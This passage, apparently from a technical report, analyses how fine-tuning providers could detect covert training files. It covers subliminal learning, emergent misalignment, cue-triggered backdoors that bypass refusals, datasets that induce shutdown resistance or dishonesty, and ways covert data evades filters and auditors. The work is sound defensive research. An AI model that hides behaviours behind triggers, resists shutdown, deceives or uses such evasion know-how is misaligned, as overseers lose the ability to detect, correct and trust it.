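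In many experiments, however, the teacher gets its trait from an instruction, and its weights don't change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation to this case. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. In two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it, the student learned a similar vector by training on the teacher's lists of numbers.

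The effect nearly vanished when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote. Undoing the change in the student's activations along the learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. A single vector therefore explains much of the effect, though perhaps not all.

This account also predicts where subliminal learning will fail. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vectors did not shift the original model's stated preference, and students did not acquire a preference for them. Vectors are also largely specific to one model, which would explain why traits rarely pass between different models.

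Blank and colleagues also reported that the preference passed only when training adjusted a small add-on instead of all the weights and used an adaptive optimizer, which scales the update for each weight separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute both conditions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they produced the effect without either in Pythia-160M, a very small open model.

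Tang and colleagues also used related versions of that model to vary how much the teacher and student had in common. In the table, "starting weights" means the random weights a model has before any training.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
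| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model isn't strictly necessary, although earlier work had suggested it was. Without one, the effect is usually tiny, but there are exceptions, including a 61-point gain in the bottom row. These models are also much smaller than commercial ones.

A trait seems to transfer better between unrelated models when the prompts cover many subjects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists this variant, called phantom transfer, among several forms of covert influence. Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text in such experiments still had associations with the trait, which a content check could detect.

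### Where the signal sits

Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher passes on its preference through how often it uses each number. They counted the first numbers in the biased teacher's lists, then filled an unbiased model's lists with random numbers in the same proportions. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four larger OLMo models, so most of the effect there came from something else. A check that examines one list at a time can't measure these frequencies, because they are a property of the whole file.

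Other researchers trace the effect to divergence tokens, the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training objective largely suppresses subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per response accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral versions of the model. But finding divergence tokens requires comparison teachers with other preferences, and a provider that doesn't know what the customer wants wouldn't know which teachers to build.

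In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much each sample contributed to a known preference, without judging the sample's content. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 30% of samples with the highest scores were enough to reproduce the full preference for dogs. The same scores separated the data less well for elephants, and in OLMo-3-7B the ranking of whole samples was close to useless. Ranking individual tokens worked better. The researchers suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many samples, so averaging over a sample hides it.

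Subliminal learning also needs a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of samples, whereas OpenAI's customers see improvements on their own tasks with 50 to 100. Gisler and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the transfer was weaker when the prompts were reworded after the teacher had answered them and before the student was trained.

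### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws and found that some of them then behaved badly on unrelated questions. GPT-4o, for instance, expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational. The effect of insecure code therefore depended on the purpose the prompt implied. Educational framing may not fully prevent misalignment, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which misalignment remained significantly above the base model's level despite this framing,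 though overall rates were well under 1%.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also reports that the original headline figure of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared a version tuned on insecure code with one tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. The test used 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13 percentage points on this test and 23 on a test of deception. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs.

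Training on reckless medical advice was more damaging and produced misalignment on the same test in all 12 models. This result is less surprising than the one for code because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm.

With insecure code, broad misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding behaviour the model was learning. For GPT-4o, where the researchers could not stop partway, much smaller training steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment. With medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and stopping in time to avoid it left too much of the task unlearned.

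*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable this misalignment is. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good samples, but the apparent recovery depended largely on differences in response length. Minor properties of the data may also explain some other results in this area.

The most common explanation is that a model already has a general representation of bad behaviour before tuning, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes similar directions in the activations of separately tuned models, and researchers have changed the models' behaviour by adjusting activations along them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's activations before tuning which questions would bring out misalignment afterwards. These results fit the explanation but don't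 show why a purpose implied in the prompt makes so much difference.

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence against pointwise detection than the other two findings because its training samples are not harmless. A competent reviewer could flag the security flaw or dangerous advice in each one, but might underestimate how serious it is. A software firm could easily upload old code with security holes, and the provider could easily treat the holes as a quality problem for the firm to deal with. The model would then lose safeguards even though nobody intended it and no teacher model supplied the trait.

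### From changed behaviour to prohibited answers

None of these studies of harmless instructions, animal preferences or insecure code trained a model to deliver chosen pieces of forbidden information. Davies and colleagues' experiment is the direct evidence that this is possible, and the other studies support only parts of their argument. Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases confirm that ordinary, accurate wording can carry a signal that a model learns and content checks miss. Lost refusals and emergent misalignment confirm that training carries over to subjects that aren't in the training file.

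A preference for an animal contains far less information than a set of technical instructions. Naming one favourite among 32 animals takes 5 bits, and it took 10,000 samples to shift a preference for dolphins by 19 points. That experiment was not designed to send as much information as possible, but it gives no reason to think that subliminal learning could convey technical instructions.

Harmless-looking data can also change what a model is able to do. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed that training open models on harmless-looking answers made them more capable of harmful tasks, though training on harmful data had a larger effect.

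Honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that an adversary might deliberately look for the harmless data that weaken refusals most. The provider could still catch this misuse by filtering prompts and answers, because a model that has only lost its refusals answers harmful requests in plain words, not through a hidden rule.

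## Checking the dataset as a whole

If a thousand harmless samples teach a model a harmful rule, the dataset must contain some evidence of the rule, because the model learned it only from those samples. But legitimate datasets contain rules too, so finding one does not prove misuse. Most published methods also do not measure the link between prompts and wording that Davies and colleagues used.

### What many samples show together

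In the simplest dataset-level check, the provider counts how often each phrase occurs in the responses and compares this with the base model's own answers to the same prompts. If 90% of an insurer's letters close with "Kind regards" and the base model uses that closing 30% of the time, the file is unusual in a way that can't be seen from any single letter.

A covert file that keeps to ordinary proportions passes this count. It still has to link responses to prompts, and a provider can measure such links with mutual information. Let Z be a feature of the prompt, such as its subject, and W the wording of the response. Then

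I(Z; W) = Σ p(z, w) · log₂ [p(z, w) / (p(z) · p(w))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of feature and wording. The result is 0 if the wording doesn't depend on the feature, and 2 bits if the feature fully determines which of four equally common wordings appears. Chance alone produces a small positive value in any finite file. With four subjects, four wordings and 1,000 samples, it averages about 0.0065 bits, so a provider that measured the right feature could hardly miss a strict rule.

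Clustering starts by turning each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Samples that follow one template can then stand out from the rest of the file.

Gradients show more directly what a model would learn from a file. A sample's gradient is the direction in which the weights would move to make its response more probable, and training follows the average over many samples. Random differences between samples partly cancel, so over N samples their sum grows only with the square root of N, while anything the samples share grows in proportion to N. Suppose that, along some direction, each gradient has a shared component of 0.1 and random variation of about 1. In a single sample, the random variation hides the shared component. Over 1,000 samples, the shared components add up to 100 and the random variation to about 32.

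*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to embeddings. It finds a main direction of variation in the file and removes samples that lie far out along it. The direction depends on the whole file, but each sample is still kept or removed based on its own score. The method relies on harmful samples lying farther from the centre, and there is no obvious reason why this would be true of covert samples that resemble the base model's usual output.

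### Predicting what training would do

A provider could also estimate the file's effect on the model instead of searching the file for patterns. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and signals from short trials to predict how well a model will learn the customer's task, but warns against treating the method as a safety filter. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict traits that the customer's task doesn't call for.

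Their method, MDF, runs the base model on each of the n samples and records the activations hᵢ at the last token. It averages them,

h̄ = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ,

and then puts test questions to the base model while adding a multiple of this average to its activations a:

a′ = a + α · h̄.

The prediction is the share of answers that show the trait. The method takes little compute because it doesn't change any weights. On Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, it took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,708 and 2,519 seconds for training on two of the datasets.

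Wang and colleagues tried MDF on four datasets meant to instil a preference without mentioning it. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in any of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Base model | MDF's prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
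| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

MDF predicted the right direction in three of four cases, though it badly underestimated the effect of the Reagan data. Training on ordinary control data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so something other than the planted preference probably caused most of that fall, which MDF did not predict.

The researchers also made these predictions under easier conditions than a provider would face. They tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a provider would have to choose α before knowing the answer, and the choice matters a great deal. In one test on the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 cut the prediction from 17.6% to zero because the model began to produce nonsense. Every sample in these files also came from the biased set, and the researchers left mixtures with ordinary data for later work.

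MDF combines the samples and then tests how the model responds to the combination, rather than just adding up verdicts. But averaging discards information about which response belonged to which prompt. Suppose the activations for a sample are roughly a part u(x) from the prompt plus a part w(y) from the response. Then h̄ is the average of u plus the average of w, and shuffling the responses among the prompts doesn't change it. A hidden wording rule consists entirely of how prompts and responses are paired. Real activations also have parts that depend on the prompt and response together, so MDF might detect something, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on such a rule.

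MDF can also find only the traits its test questions cover. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a business-skills dataset and found after deployment that the data had made the model more dishonest. If a developer can miss such an effect in data it chose itself, a provider will struggle to list in advance every effect a customer's file might have.

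Ye and colleagues used an automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that shift one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, and many of them read like ordinary training data. In a study of 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that the data induced. They succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but this overstates its ability, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. The model identified the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Both had a list of eight options, which a provider would not have.

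The effects seem to depend largely on the data rather than on which model is trained, so trying to predict them is reasonable. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each of the 6,575 datasets, and 72% of the datasets shifted the behaviour in all five. Among the datasets that every auditing model misjudged, 53% did so.

### Comparing two sets of responses

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for the concepts a dataset would teach without naming them beforehand. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept such as formality. Their data are preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Statistical tests identify the features that differ between the preferred and rejected responses, and a person then decides which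 of these concepts the model should learn. Using this method, the researchers found that training on Dolci, a common open dataset, made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

A file for supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses, but a provider could compare each customer response yᵢ with the base model's own answer yᵢ′. For a feature with value φ, the average difference is

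d = (1/N) · Σᵢ [φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′)].

A standard test divides the shift d by its standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, N. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation cannot be detected in one sample, but it equals one standard error with 100 samples and ten standard errors with 10,000.

This is only a sum of pointwise scores. It improves on counting yes-or-no verdicts because the scores are graded, so many slight shifts can add up to a clear one. The same is true of averaging a file's scores along any fixed direction in the activations. Ye and colleagues mention persona vectors (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025), which are directions that represent character traits, among the tools for screening data. If a covert file uses the base model's own responses in their usual proportions, d stays near zero for every feature that depends only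 on the response. Only a feature that captures how prompts and responses are paired could reveal the rule.

### The same regularities in honest data

A furniture retailer might want a model to sort its catalogue. Each prompt describes a product, and each response is one of four stockroom codes the firm invented, which the base model would almost never produce. The product type fully determines the code, so if the codes are equally common, the mutual information between prompts and responses is 2 bits. The samples may form four neat clusters, and their gradients have a lot in common because they all teach one scheme. A check that looks for departures from the base model would rank this file as more suspicious than a covert one whose responses are typical of that model.

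The retailer is paying for these departures, so the provider can't treat them as evidence of misuse. It could instead measure the link between prompt and wording that the stated task doesn't explain. If T is the correct answer to the request, this is I(Z; W | T), the link between prompt and wording among samples with the same correct answer. It is zero for the retailer, because the correct answer is the code itself, so T determines the wording. In a covert file, several wordings are equally correct, but the choice among them still depends on the prompt, so the quantity is above zero.

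Honest files can have unexplained links too. If one clerk at the insurer handles fires and signs off with "Kind regards", while another handles thefts and signs off with "Best wishes", the closing depends on the subject though nothing in the task explains it. Suppose one file in 10,000 is covert, and a check flags it along with 1% of the honest files. The provider then has to investigate about 100 honest customers for every covert one. Such a flag could justify a fine-tuning audit or a question to the customer, but hardly a rejection.

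Predicted effects have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on secure code, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 47.9%, slightly more than after training on insecure code (45.4%). MDF predicted about 45% for both. A provider that rejected files because of a predicted rise in unsafe answers would turn away a firm with secure code.

### Searching for an unknown rule

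If the provider tries M four-way rules, the chance that at least one of them fits every sample in a harmless file of N samples is at most M · (1/4)ᴺ. With a million rules, this limit is about 0.95 for ten samples, which is too high to rule out a coincidence, but below one in a million for 20 samples. The provider therefore needs few extra samples to test a long list of rules, provided that the right rule is on it.

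The provider can't put every possible rule on the list. With N different prompts there are 4ᴺ ways to assign the wordings, and every file, harmless or not, fits one of them perfectly. Looser tests also produce many false alarms. A provider that tests 10,000 features at the 1% level should expect about 100 from an ordinary file.

Instead of relying on the list, the provider could use the training procedure to search for links. It could tune a model on half the file and measure how well it predicts the wording in the other half, then repeat this after shuffling equivalent responses among prompts with the same correct answer. If the shuffle makes the wording much harder to predict, the original file contains a link that a model can learn, whatever the link is. The retailer would pass this check and the two clerks would not. The check would require at least two extra training runs, it makes sense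 only where responses are interchangeable, and it is a suggestion without experimental support.

Ordinary samples mixed into the file weaken all of these tests. Suppose a fraction q of the samples follows a known four-way rule and the rest match it only by chance. The number of matches then exceeds the chance level by about

q · √(3N)

standard deviations. For 1,000 samples this is 55 if the whole file is covert, 5.5 if a tenth of it is, and 0.55 if one sample in a hundred is. Restoring the last figure to 5.5 would take 100,000 samples. If the ordinary samples concern other subjects, however, clustering can separate them again and undo much of the dilution.

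Davies and colleagues expect dilution to make detection across samples harder, and they showed that a model can still learn a hidden rule when the responses are more varied. But dilution may also weaken what the file teaches. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of a planted preference depended on the proportion of planted samples, so 2,000 in a file of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Earlier research on hidden triggers found that the absolute number of planted samples mattered. Nobody seems to have settled which pattern holds for hidden wording rules.

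A customer can also spread samples over several jobs. If each job starts from the previous job's model, the provider should run its tests on all the files together. Splitting the data across accounts is less of a threat at this stage, because each account trains a separate model unless the provider lets one account continue from another's. A customer is more likely to use extra accounts to find out which files get rejected.

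### Tests on covert data

Draganov and colleagues ran the broadest test of data-level defences. Their files passed keyword filters and a judge model but still trained models to favour one of four targets, including Ronald Reagan and Catholicism. The researchers tested 11 defences, some of which used exact knowledge of how they had made the data.

A comparison of word frequencies flagged 4–5% of the planted samples. A judge model that first read 1,000 samples to identify suspicious themes flagged about 1% or less, and a judge with a full description of the method and target flagged at most 5.8%. The first two flagged planted samples no more often than they flagged clean ones. Four methods that look for clusters or outliers among embeddings also failed. After each method removed the samples it flagged, a tuned GPT-4.1 mini still named the planted favourite in 30–82% of its answers, while models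 trained on clean data almost never did. The embeddings came from a separate, small language model, so these results are only weak evidence about checks on the activations or gradients of the model the customer is tuning.

All of these filters are meant to remove bad samples, which is harder than deciding whether to trust a whole file. One was a classifier trained to sort samples into five groups, one for clean samples and one for each of the four target preferences. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its filtering stopped only one of the four preferences. Over 1,000 samples, though, 300 correct answers instead of 200 is about eight standard deviations above chance, so pooling the results of even a very weak filter could identify a bad file with some confidence. However, this classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same four preferences, which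 a real provider would not have.

The researchers also rebuilt two of Davies and colleagues' datasets with harmless questions. A GPT-5 judge, reading one sample at a time, flagged all 1,035 covert samples in each and none of the 1,035 controls. The judge had a full description of the scheme, including the hidden rule, and the controls were plain quiz questions, so it could tell the covert samples from the controls by the form of the request alone. Honest requests of the same form would have matched the rule about a quarter of the time, as the bound for single samples implies.

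Word counts, clustering and MDF have thus been tested on only one kind of covert data, planted preferences. No published work appears to have tested mutual information, gradient directions or feature comparisons on data built to carry prohibited answers past pointwise checks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* used several kinds of covert data, most of which OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag at all, but it has an agent read the dataset instead of computing a statistic.

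### Rewriting the responses

A provider could also remove hidden information without finding it, by having another model rewrite every response before training. If the new wording depended only on the meaning of the original, this would erase any signal in the choice between equivalent phrases, but not a signal in the meaning itself, such as the choice between several correct answers to an open question.

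Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every response in their planted datasets. The table shows how often the tuned models named the planted favourite. For the comparison columns, they removed a random tenth of the samples and left the rest unchanged.

| Favourite | GPT-4.1, original | GPT-4.1, rewritten | GPT-4.1 mini, original | GPT-4.1 mini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
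| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

The researchers call these reductions marginal, which understates them. In GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting more than halved three of the four preferences, though it did not remove them. The researchers suggest that models may associate a target with patterns of framing as well as wording. A rewritten sentence usually stays close to the original, so it would partly preserve these patterns.

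A hidden rule about equivalent phrases might be easier to erase, because the provider could pick a phrase at random each time. How much such changes hurt customers depends on what they want from fine-tuning. A rewriter would replace much of the insurer's phrasing with that of a general model, and it could introduce errors into text where exact words have legal force. Drawing new responses from the base model would defeat the purpose of tuning.

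Rewriting the stockroom codes would ruin the retailer's data, but the provider could require each response to contain only a code. This would leave no extra wording to carry a signal, and the retailer would lose nothing. A customer could still misuse the codes themselves, so the provider would have to check that the codes match the products.

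## Testing the tuned model before it is served

A provider can train the model and test how it behaves, rather than trying to predict this from the training file. OpenAI and Microsoft already run tests before deployment, but a model that misbehaves only when its owner prompts it in a certain way can pass them. To detect such a model, the provider has to use the training file and the weights of both the base and tuned models, which an outsider doesn't have.

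### Behaviour that needs a cue

Suppose a customer trains a model to refuse harmful requests from everyone except a person who opens with an agreed phrase. A standard safety benchmark puts the same questions to every model, and none of them contains the phrase. If a share p of the possible test questions would bring out a behaviour, the probability that n randomly chosen questions reveal it at least once is

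1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test question independently has probability p of triggering the harmful behavior, the chance that at least one of 330 questions triggers it is 96% when p is 1% and 28% when p is 0.1%. If the behavior appears only in response to a particular cue and none of the questions contain it, p is 0, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini tested tuned models on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions. Their published excerpts give results for five models tuned to give harmful answers when given a cue. These models answered between 0.7% and 14% of the questions harmfully without the cue, and between 31% and 84% with it. Five models tuned on harmless data scored between 1.7% and 7.3% on the benchmark without the cue, so a threshold just above 7.3% would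 have caught only two of the five harmful models in that test.

The cue has to appear in the training file, though, and the provider can look for it there.

### How a fine-tuning audit works

In a fine-tuning audit, the auditor reads the training file to decide how to test the model. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, as the auditor. It worked as an agent, choosing each step itself and seeing the result before continuing, until it had enough evidence.

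The auditor could read individual samples, or have a smaller model summarise the whole training file in blocks. It could send the same prompt to the base and tuned models and compare their answers. It could run the benchmark unchanged, or adapt the questions to patterns in the training file. It could also write and run short programs.

A typical audit begins with a few training samples. If they share an odd instruction, the auditor asks both the tuned model and the base model a harmful question, with and without that instruction. The base model serves as a control, because a harmful answer from both models could not be attributed to the fine-tuning. In one audit, when given the instruction from the training file, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the benchmark questions and the base model gave none.

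At the end, the auditor writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 2 mean minimal risk, and scores of 9 or 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures. The provider flags every job that scores at or above a threshold T.

An audit limited to viewing training samples and questioning the models took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The researchers' tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so price is not the obstacle to auditing.

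### What the audits detected

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 into eight harmful and five harmless models. The harmful models included some with a hidden cue, some that answered encoded requests, some trained on insecure code, and one trained on numbers from a misaligned model. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 for each model with each set of tools. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

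| Auditor's tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Viewing samples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Samples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Samples, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
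| All tools, including programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten combined audits with samples and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor detected 56.2% of harmful jobs with all tools, compared with 23.1% when it could only view the data and 19.4% when it could only run the benchmark. Questioning the models was almost useless without the data, because the auditor had no basis for choosing what to ask.

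The differences among the better setups are much less reliable. Each setup had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false positive rate of 1% means one audit. With all tools, one harmless audit scored 9 and none scored 10. A provider that raised T from 9 to 10 to remove that false alarm would have cut its detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Taking away the ability to run programs seems to greatly reduce detection at 1% false positives but makes almost no difference at 5%, so the reduction looks more like chance variation in a few scores than a real effect of losing that ability.

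One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range is valid only if the audits covered 100 unrelated jobs, but the researchers audited five jobs 20 times each. They also chose the threshold on the same audits they used to measure the result, which usually makes a detector look more accurate than it is.

Combining audits is more promising. An auditor can fixate on a few samples, so scores for the same model vary from run to run. The researchers ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to another auditor, which could read the full records, investigate further and set the final score. When the auditors could only view samples and ask questions, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten audits would cost about $10, plus the final review. Using ten reduces the effect of an unlucky run, but copies of the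 same auditor probably miss the same problems. Even with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 3%.

The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. With samples and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model from Alibaba, gave harmless jobs low scores but could not get the harmful models to misbehave. All three are now old, and a current model might do better.

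A customer who knows about the audit could also write samples that confuse or mislead the auditor. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated adversary could succeed.

None of the eight harmful models was trained on Davies and colleagues' datasets. An audit succeeds when the auditor finds a prompt that makes the tuned model answer harmfully and then recognises the answer as harmful. A model that follows a hidden wording rule gives a routine-looking reply even when it receives the right prompt, so the auditor would have to work out the rule before it could recognise the reply as harmful. The most similar model in the test was trained on numbers, and its training samples contained no hint of what it would learn. The auditor detected that model least often, and when it did, it was often because the prompts themselves looked suspicious.

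### Ten harmful jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider audits 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, with the all-tools detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. It should expect to detect about 6 of the harmful jobs and get about 100 false alarms from the 9,990 harmless ones.

In general, if π is the share of jobs that are harmful, β the detection rate and α the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

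πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In this example, only about 5% of flagged jobs, or one in 19, are harmful. If a provider closed every flagged account, it would remove 18 honest customers for each dishonest one and still serve four harmful models. The audit is much more useful for choosing which jobs to inspect more closely. Staff would examine about 106 jobs instead of 10,000, and the share of harmful jobs among them would be more than 50 times as high as among all jobs.

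For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800. To show that an audit is that accurate, a provider would have to run it on more than 5,000 different harmless jobs without a false alarm. Five jobs are far too few, but a large provider could use jobs from its past customers.

The share of harmful jobs is an assumption, and no provider seems to publish the actual figure. If one job in 100 were harmful, 36% of the flags would be correct.

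### Why harmless jobs score high

The auditor often found real problems in models trained on harmless data. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, one model answered a lightly disguised harmful request that the base model had refused. Another, trained on Kashmiri texts, tried to answer dangerous questions in that language, though its answers were mostly gibberish. The auditor gave that model 4 out of 10 in one report.

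A third file contained 5,000 protein sequences paired with associated diseases. The model tuned on it answered some dangerous biological questions that the base model refused, but only when they were worded like the training prompts. The auditor gave this model a 6 and also objected to its short, confident claims about disease. The auditor gave another 6 to a model tuned on teaching material with deliberate security flaws, because it had begun to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it.

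The risk score measures how dangerous a model is, but in the test the researchers judged whether an audit was correct by what they had set out to train. An honest customer can end up with a dangerous model, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. A more capable auditor makes this problem worse because it is better at drawing harmful answers out of any model, including an insurer's. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in how they framed the problem.

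A provider could reduce the harm from such flags by asking separately whether the model is safe to serve and whether the customer meant it to be unsafe. The protein model might justify a delay while the provider restores its refusals, but it would not justify a ban. The auditor can answer the first question by comparing the tuned model with the base model, but answering the second requires judging whether the training file makes sense for the customer's stated purpose.

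The five harmless jobs included deliberately difficult cases, so the false positive rate might be lower among ordinary customers. It might also be higher, since five files can't represent everything businesses upload.

### Reading the change in activations

An audit that works through prompts and answers has to guess the right prompt. The provider can also compare how the two models process text that has nothing to do with the customer's file. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and tuned models on 10,000 pieces of general text and recorded the activations at the first five tokens. For each position j they averaged the difference,

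δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the tuned model − hⱼ of the base model).

Two methods make the difference between the tuned and original models' activations readable. The first converts the difference into the words it most resembles. The second adds a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates what the training changed. When the second method was applied to a model tuned on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with cake recipes.

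The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. They tested it on 33 tuned models built on seven base models. Some had learned false facts, some gave reckless advice, some played a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, or 82% when it asked no questions. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The comparison also revealed the preference for cats, which nobody could have found by reading the number lists, though the test included only one such model.

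These percentages measure how well the agent described the training. The researchers didn't ask it to separate harmful jobs from harmless ones, so the percentages are not detection rates. A correct description of the insurer's model would mention claims and policyholders, which the provider already knew about from the insurer. A description is more useful when it differs from what the customer said. If a model tuned on supposed insurance letters showed traces of toxicology, the provider would have good reason to investigate.

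The traces seem to come from overfitting. If all the samples share a theme, the model can improve on all of them by shifting its activations in a constant direction. When the researchers removed that shift, the model did worse on its training data. Models tuned on a broad range of conversations showed little or no trace. Mixing general text into a narrow file weakened the traces substantially, sometimes with only one general text for every ten original samples.

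Later work suggests that the training method matters even more. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then compared how well several tools could identify it. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy varied widely between models with the same visible behaviour. Mixing in unrelated training data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, so dilution may not hide a behaviour as dependably as Minder and colleagues' results imply.

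The researchers also trained 96 models on responses written by other models that already had a quirk, and the oracle's average accuracy on these was 16.3%, down from 41.1%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that these responses have a more natural style and so leave a weaker trace in the tuned model. This is a problem for fine-tuning providers because customers often use a model to write their samples, and a covert file can consist entirely of ordinary model output. However, the student always had a different base model from the model that wrote the responses, and no base model had more than about a billion parameters.

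The tools generally worked better when they could compare the tuned model with its original, which a fine-tuning provider always has.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), activation oracles recognised models tuned on bad advice about as well as Minder and colleagues' method did, even when ordinary conversations made up half the training data. But in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that existing oracles give vague answers and make things up, and that their own improved training increased the oracles' abilities only marginally. An oracle that invents a hidden behaviour in an insurer's model would add to the 100 false alarms.

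Tools that rely on an average, as MDF does to predict what a file will teach, would be poor at detecting a hidden wording rule. The average might still show that something changed, such as the type of task, but nobody appears to have tested this on Davies and colleagues' data.

### Asking the tuned model what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They tuned several hundred copies of a base model, each to have a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of those copies describe its own behaviour. The provider can attach the same weights to a customer's model and prompt it to describe anything unusual about its behaviour.

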